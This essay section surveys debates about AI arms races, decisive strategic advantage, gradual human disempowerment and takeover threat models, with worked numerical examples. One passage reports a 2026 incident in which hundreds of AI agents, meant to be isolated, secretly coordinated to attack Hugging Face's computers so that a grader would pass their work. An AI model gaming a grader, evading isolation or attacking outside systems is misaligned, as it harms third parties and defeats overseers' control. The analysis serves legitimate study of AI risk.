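*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) dealt with cooperation on this scale. Several authors had called for regulation to slow AI development and give people time to make it safe. Others had replied that regulation would fail because countries compete, and some pointed to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds.

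In an abstract on the same subject, Shulman (2011) named three possible differences from the nuclear race. A small lead in AI research could produce a massive military advantage, the research could cause a catastrophe by accident, and an arms control treaty could be harder to verify and enforce. The United States had nuclear weapons four years before the Soviet Union but did not use that lead to disarm it. If Shulman was right about the size of the advantage, a government with a much shorter lead in AI might be more tempted to disarm its rivals.

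The danger of an accident gives each side a reason to be careful, but it may not be enough. In an invented example, two equally good projects can each be careful or hasty. A careful project has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that destroys everything, and a hasty one has a 20% chance. A hasty project always finishes before a careful one. If both take the same approach, each wins half the time. Each project values its own safe AI at 100 and a disaster at 0. The table shows the average result for one project, depending on how much it values a safe AI built by its rival.

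| What the two projects do | Rival's safe AI is worth 90 | Rival's safe AI is worth 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both are careful | 93.1 | 58.8 |
| This one hurries, the rival is careful | 80 | 80 |
| This one is careful, the rival hurries | 72 | 16 |
| Both hurry | 76 | 48 |

If the rival's safe AI is worth 90, a project does best by being careful unless it expects the rival to hurry, so reliable inspections might be enough to keep both careful. If it is worth only 20, each project does better by hurrying whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had been careful. Because each project would still want to cheat under inspections, an agreement would also need a penalty worth more than about 21 units.

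With two projects, one gains by hurrying against a careful rival if the rival's safe AI is worth less than about 63 to it. With ten equal projects, the threshold rises to about 80 because a careful project wins only a tenth of the time, so even fairly mild hostility could start a race.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman later studied a more general model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. According to a summary by MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. LessWrong's *AI arms race* adds the surprising result that information also increases the risks. One possible reason is that a team that learns it is slightly behind can see how much safety work it would have to skip to take the lead.

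### When an agreement could replace a winner

A government that has cheated and built a dominant AI can ignore any penalty, so an agreement can replace a single winner only if the other parties usually discover and stop a secret project before it finishes. If a secret project takes 18 months and inspectors usually find it within six, the other parties have a year to act, but if it takes only three months, the inspectors will usually be too late.

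The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, cites Shulman's 2009 work in arguing that private developers are less likely to stay hidden as governments improve their surveillance. Shulman's 2010 proposal to use tested emulations as inspectors was another way to shorten the time to discovery, but an agreement that depends on them can't work until digital minds exist. An agreement meant to delay the first digital minds would have to rely on human inspectors and on things they can count, such as computers.

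Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), researchers at MIRI, have proposed an agreement of this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until people could develop superintelligence safely, while everyone kept access to current, safe AI applications. Verification is central to the plan because the parties don't trust one another. Like Goertzel's Nanny, the agreement is meant to gain time, but it doesn't require anyone to build a superhuman AI first. It therefore avoids Chalmers's problem of a Nanny that arrives one level too late. However, governments would have to hold back at the same time, which Goertzel had thought unlikely.

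## How the question was taken up after 2012, and what AI development shows so far

Muehlhauser and Helm left competing superintelligences out of their 2012 discussion for lack of space. Over the next four years Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson each wrote at length about whether there would be one dominant power or many. In the 2020s companies began to compete against each other with real AI systems, and researchers could measure some of what the earlier authors had to imagine.

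### Local and global growth

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated his dispute with Hanson as a question about returns on investment. An AI, or a population of AIs, spends some of its thinking on better hardware and algorithms, which then let it think more. If the returns are poor, progress stalls. A laboratory might build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that a million of them achieve only a little more than one does. If the returns are about as good as the world economy gets now, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson, AIs speed up growth gradually and no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of it. If the returns are much better, the first AI to get them can improve very quickly, before it needs any new chip factories.

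Yudkowsky also discussed why, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the country that knows most doesn't keep pulling further ahead. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. Hanson had made this point about leaks earlier, and Yudkowsky now used it to describe two extremes.

| | Extremely local growth | Extremely global growth |
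| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| Exchange of improvements between AIs | Difficult, because their designs differ | Easy, because their designs are alike |
| New discoveries | Projects keep them secret | Projects earn more by selling them |
| A very large AI | Remains one agent | Splits into parts with their own goals |
| Small leads | Become enormous near the end | Stay small |
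| Result | A singleton | Much trade and no global coordination |

Yudkowsky noted that a real case could mix the two columns, but he thought very high returns would produce a single winner whatever the other rows looked like. In his example, a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence and nanotechnology within five seconds. A rival is very unlikely to find the same trick in that time, and the discoverer has no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars. He said he didn't find this example plausible. It shows that a steep enough curve makes the number of competitors irrelevant, but it gives no reason to expect a curve anywhere near that steep.

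He still leaned towards local growth, mainly because he expected high returns. A lesser reason was that AI projects in 2013 used very different designs, but on this point he had moved towards Hanson. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing improvements, and he now thought the case with many AIs "not completely unthinkable". AI has since moved further towards shared designs, and most leading language models are variations on the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017.

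People wouldn't necessarily share in global growth. Nobody can install a new algorithm in a brain, so Yudkowsky compared humans to a country that bars foreign investment and can stay poor indefinitely while others grow rich. He thought that under global growth, one Friendly AI among a million cooperating AIs might secure a millionth of the universe for human purposes, which is still a great deal of matter and energy, whereas local growth would leave humans with everything or nothing.

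He also considered a middle case, in which many AIs are the default outcome but a careful project with enough money, computers and good researchers could get far enough ahead to become a singleton. Such a project would be at a disadvantage because it would have to check each change to its AI for safety, while its rivals did not.

### Bostrom's two durations

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has one chapter on decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead large enough for complete world domination, and another on multipolar scenarios. Which of them applies depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts and how much time separates the leading project from the next.

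How much a three-month lead matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts a week, the leader finishes almost three months before its rival starts. If it lasts six months, the leader is halfway through when the rival starts, and if it lasts ten years, the leader is only 2.5% of the way through. Bostrom thought that two projects would hardly ever be in a fast takeoff at the same time, that several probably would be in a slow one, and that a takeoff lasting months could go either way.

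To estimate the speed, he proposed that

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from the project's staff and outside researchers. If the AI becomes good enough at design, it eventually supplies most of the effort itself, and Bostrom called the point where this happens the crossover. Effort could then rise very quickly, and intelligence would rise with it unless recalcitrance rose just as quickly. He considered a slow takeoff improbable.

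To estimate the gap between projects, he looked at past technology races. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union. If gaps in AI are similar, a takeoff of a few days would almost always leave one leader, and a takeoff of several decades almost never would. The historical gaps are therefore most informative about very fast and very slow takeoffs, where the answer is already fairly clear.

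Whoever has the advantage might also choose not to use it. Human leaders may hold back because they dislike risk, doubt that an attack would succeed, or depend on subordinates who might refuse. Bostrom thought these restraints would often be weaker for an AI. For example, an AI wouldn't need an army's loyalty if copies of itself did the work. It would still need to know that it was far enough ahead, which would be hard if its rivals hid their progress.

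The multipolar chapter takes much of its economics from Hanson, but adds that a world with many powers just after the first superintelligence could have only one a few years later. If emulations arrive first, for example, somebody may later design an AI far better than any of them, and this second transition gives everyone another chance to become the single dominant power. The emulations could also form superorganisms or unite by treaty.

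### Hanson's clans

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that emulations come first and that no project takes over. It describes the resulting world in far more detail than his papers had. The economy doubles about once a month, and a typical emulation runs at about a thousand times human speed. Most emulations live in a few dense cities, and most are copied from a group of no more than about a thousand people. The whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar, which would feel like one or two thousand years to most of the inhabitants.

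Copies of the same person form a clan, which its members rely on for advice, finance and legal protection. This is closer to Shulman's picture than Hanson's 2010 blog reply was. But clan members also belong to firms, cities and work teams with members of other clans, which gives them reasons to be loyal to more than their own clan.

Even among a thousand clans, a small number might hold most of the power. Suppose the second-largest clan is half as large as the largest, the third is a third as large, and so on. The largest would have 13% of the population, and the 24 largest would have more members than the other 976 combined.

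In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman argued that such societies could be very dangerous to live in. If wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened as often as they have in the past, but at digital speed, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them. For example, if a country averages one such upheaval per century, a society running a thousand times faster would have one about every five weeks, and a human with 50 years left to live would have to survive 500.

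Conquest could also become more profitable. An army that kills a human population destroys most of what the country produces, whereas an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the computers undamaged and then use them. Elections would also be vulnerable, because anyone who could mass-produce minds that support a cause could outvote everyone else.

Bostrom and Shulman concluded that human security requires an extremely stable peace, regulation of how digital minds reproduce, and some way to see what happens inside privately owned computers. Many independent powers could agree to these conditions, but whoever enforced them would need much of the authority that Bostrom had attributed to a singleton.

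### Losing control without a winner

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans could lose control permanently even if no AI tries to take it. Its premise is that institutions have had to serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture whose members can't feed themselves dies out.

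AI could remove these needs one by one. A company might replace its staff because AIs are cheaper, and later its managers because AIs decide faster. A government that gets its revenue from automated industry would lose much of its reason to please voters. AIs might also write most of what people read and provide much of their companionship, so ideas that would once have ruined the people who held them could spread. Each change would make the next more likely. For example, a population that has grown fond of AIs may vote to give them more authority, and an automated industry could pay for lobbying.

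None of these steps requires a superintelligence, a secret plan or an agreement among AIs. Muehlhauser and Salamon feared in 2012 that humans would lose their bargaining power to a population of machines, but the machines they had in mind were far superior to humans and had different goals. Later risk research has treated the new scenario as a separate type. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of possible disasters, lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and "multi-agent", with no single AI or event as its cause.

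In the online discussion of the paper, one defender reduced the argument to two competing teams of humans and AIs. Team A tells its AIs to make the team as powerful as possible, while Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The defender predicted that A would survive but that its humans would lose power. If human supervision reduces B's growth by just 1% each week (an invented figure), A will be twice as large as B after 70 weeks.

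The conclusion depends on what A can do with its greater size. If A can destroy B or buy everything B needs, supervision disappears. If both must obey a law that protects the smaller team, B becomes poorer relative to A but keeps its humans in charge, much like Hanson's "rich but marginalized lineage" of people who refuse to copy themselves.

### Who would still hold power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, accepts that most people could lose their influence this way but doubts that everyone would. Its author thinks the convincing versions of this scenario either depend on AIs failing to do what their owners want or end with a few humans in control.

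The economic part of this reply is that even if wages disappear, the income from the machines goes to their human owners, unless AIs acquire property of their own. If AIs earn wages, copying may push those wages down to the cost of running them, as in Hanson's emulation economy, and governments can tax anything they earn above that. If AIs earned 60% of all income and people the other 40%, a 50% tax on the AIs' wages would raise the human share to 70%.

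In the political part of the notes, the author asks how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power, given that they could ask truthful AIs for advice and would hear about the danger in time. These leaders are few and deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. The author guesses that if AIs reliably do what people want, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AIs that don't do what people want. Nothing in the notes supports that ratio.

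The author also tried to construct the best case for the other side, and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, there are about 20 leading companies in several rival blocs, and their AIs don't seek power but are slightly misaligned. People gain an advantage over one another by giving these AIs more freedom, then adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Those who object build fewer companies and own less each year. Competition causes most of the harm, so the scenario depends on there being many companies.

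Defenders of the paper answered that formal ownership can lose its meaning. Britain's tax authority collects money in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. A critic replied that Parliament had fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him, and that his successors gave up power with that example in mind. On this reading, the history supports the older fear of a violent takeover at least as well as the fear of a gradual one.

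If the sceptics are right, the result is a small group of human powers with AIs that obey them. For someone outside that group, this may be little better than rule by AIs. That person would have no influence, however many AIs or companies there were.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios for a different omission. They include many feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the decline, as if societies would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects political movements, backlash and conflict, and thinks these could begin before the technology arrives. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, the expectation of superintelligence could disrupt a society whether or not superintelligence is near. He calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

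He is surely right that people will react. Voters might force governments to slow AI down, but a government that expects the winner to take everything might instead rush to win, which is the self-fulfilling prophecy Hanson feared in 2008. Timing also matters, because a general strike would lose much of its power once companies no longer need workers.

### How close the competitors are

In 2008, each author made up a number for one project's lead over another. The research organisation Epoch AI now tracks something similar with an index that combines many tests of AI capability. First place among publicly available models has passed back and forth between a few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Open models, which anyone can download and run, have usually caught up with the best closed ones within a year or two.

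This record counts against the idea that one project would pull far ahead early and stay ahead. It also fits Hanson's claim that innovations leak, since developers hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and can study each other's products. A lag of a few months matters little in today's economy, but it would matter much more if capability doubled every two months.

The measurements cover only models that developers have made available for testing, and a company may have a better one that it uses only internally. This matters more as models become useful for AI research, because a developer might then gain more by keeping its best model than by selling access to it. Competitors would have no product to study, and the public index would still show a close race after one developer had won it. Index scores also do not measure a company's power, because companies whose models score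 nearly the same may have very different numbers of computers.

Present-day AI has features of both extremes in Yudkowsky's table. Systems have similar designs and improvements spread quickly, as in global growth. But only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and they keep much of their research secret, as in local growth. Hardly anyone in 2008 pictured this combination. Yudkowsky's examples often involved a small team with a decisive insight, while Hanson expected the whole economy to share the gains.

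### Seven hundred agents with a common aim

Counting companies doesn't show how many independent actors there are if one company's AIs can organise themselves. An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence on this. During a security test, AI agents at OpenAI attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

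Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to make the automated grader pass their work anyway. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, which often delegated parts of it. Together they did things that none could have done alone. So large groups of current agents can divide up work and pursue a plan for days, even when their owners mean to keep them apart.

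It is less clear that the agents cooperated because they were copies. The test used more than one model, and METR did not compare groups of identical agents with mixed ones. The agents also did not need a shared final goal. Each was trying to pass its own task, but one grader marked them all, so a trick that worked for one would help the rest, and even unrelated agents would have had that reason to cooperate.

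Sotala had cited Olson's argument that selfish members of large groups contribute too little to the common good. Some of the agents contributed more than that argument predicts, risking failure on their own tasks to get information for the others. But several of them already believed that the grader would disqualify them, so they had little to lose. The coordinating agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts", the problem that one of Muehlhauser's readers had predicted for groups of copies that think alike.

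The other 500 agents may not have been refusing. METR found that nearly all the agents using the message board at the time of the attack took part, and many of the rest were active earlier or later. But OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, most of which never appeared on the board. METR also warned that its data was missing some activity, and that it had relied heavily on AIs to read the data it had.

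The group was far from being an independent power. It ran on OpenAI's computers, and its activity declined when many of the runs ended. All of its agents came from one company, so the incident is not evidence that agents from rival companies would cooperate. Still, several hundred agents managed a limited form of joint action without the careful loyalty tests that Shulman had thought a superorganism would need.

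### If AIs do the research

AI companies are competing closely at a time when people still do much of the research and ideas move between companies. Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens after this period. In his 2008 reply about UberTool, he argued that a company can pull ahead through better research only if it produces most of the progress it uses. The dispute is now about whether AI companies will reach that point, and whether one of them will reach it alone.

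*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives reasons to expect AIs to take over much of the research. The computing power available for running AIs was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. If the trends last until AIs do as much research as people, AIs will do far more than people a year later. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade.

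Those figures are for all AIs in the world, so they don't show who benefits. In an invented example, human and AI researchers each do one unit of work a year at the start. Every company can use the human research. The leading company owns 20% of the AI researchers, its closest rival owns 10%, and each keeps its AIs' discoveries to itself.

| Time after AIs match human research | Research the leader can use | Research the rival can use | Leader's advantage |
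| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 1.2 | 1.1 | 9% |
| One year | 6.0 | 3.5 | 71% |
| Two years | 126 | 64 | 98% |

At the start the two companies are nearly equal, because most of what they use is public. Two years later almost everything each one uses is its own, and the leader has nearly twice as much as the other. A close race before the change can therefore be followed by a widening gap.

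But the advantage levels off near a factor of two, because the leader has only twice as many AI researchers. To get further ahead, it has to use its research to gain a larger share of the world's computers, or discover ways to make its AIs much more productive than the rival's. If the rival can steal or buy those discoveries within a few weeks, most of the advantage disappears. Hanson's question about leaks and Yudkowsky's question about returns are as important in this example as they were in 2008.

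Progress also faces physical limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that progress will speed up most in fields like mathematics and computer science, and least where researchers have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. It also estimates that the largest training runs can grow only about 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as the supply of electrical power. A leader that needs power stations and chip factories has to deal with suppliers and governments, which gives others time to notice and a way to interfere.

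People who expect a fast takeoff now often worry as much about humans using AI to seize power as about an AI seizing it. The Forethought paper lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among its main dangers. It recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. These measures are meant to create a multipolar world, so Yudkowsky's 2008 objection still applies, that each additional project is another chance for a fatal mistake.

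The other side expects people and institutions to intervene. Jedlička considers uninterrupted technical progress highly unlikely in a real society, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says that a few well-advised leaders could coordinate. Any intervention would have to be quick. The Forethought paper calculates that if events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide on a reply.

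How the lead changes hands in future may eventually help settle the question. If companies hand more of their research to their own AIs and the lead still passes from one company to another, Hanson's view of leaks will look more plausible than it does now. If one company holds the lead for longer and longer, or stops releasing its best models, that would be early evidence for Yudkowsky's view.
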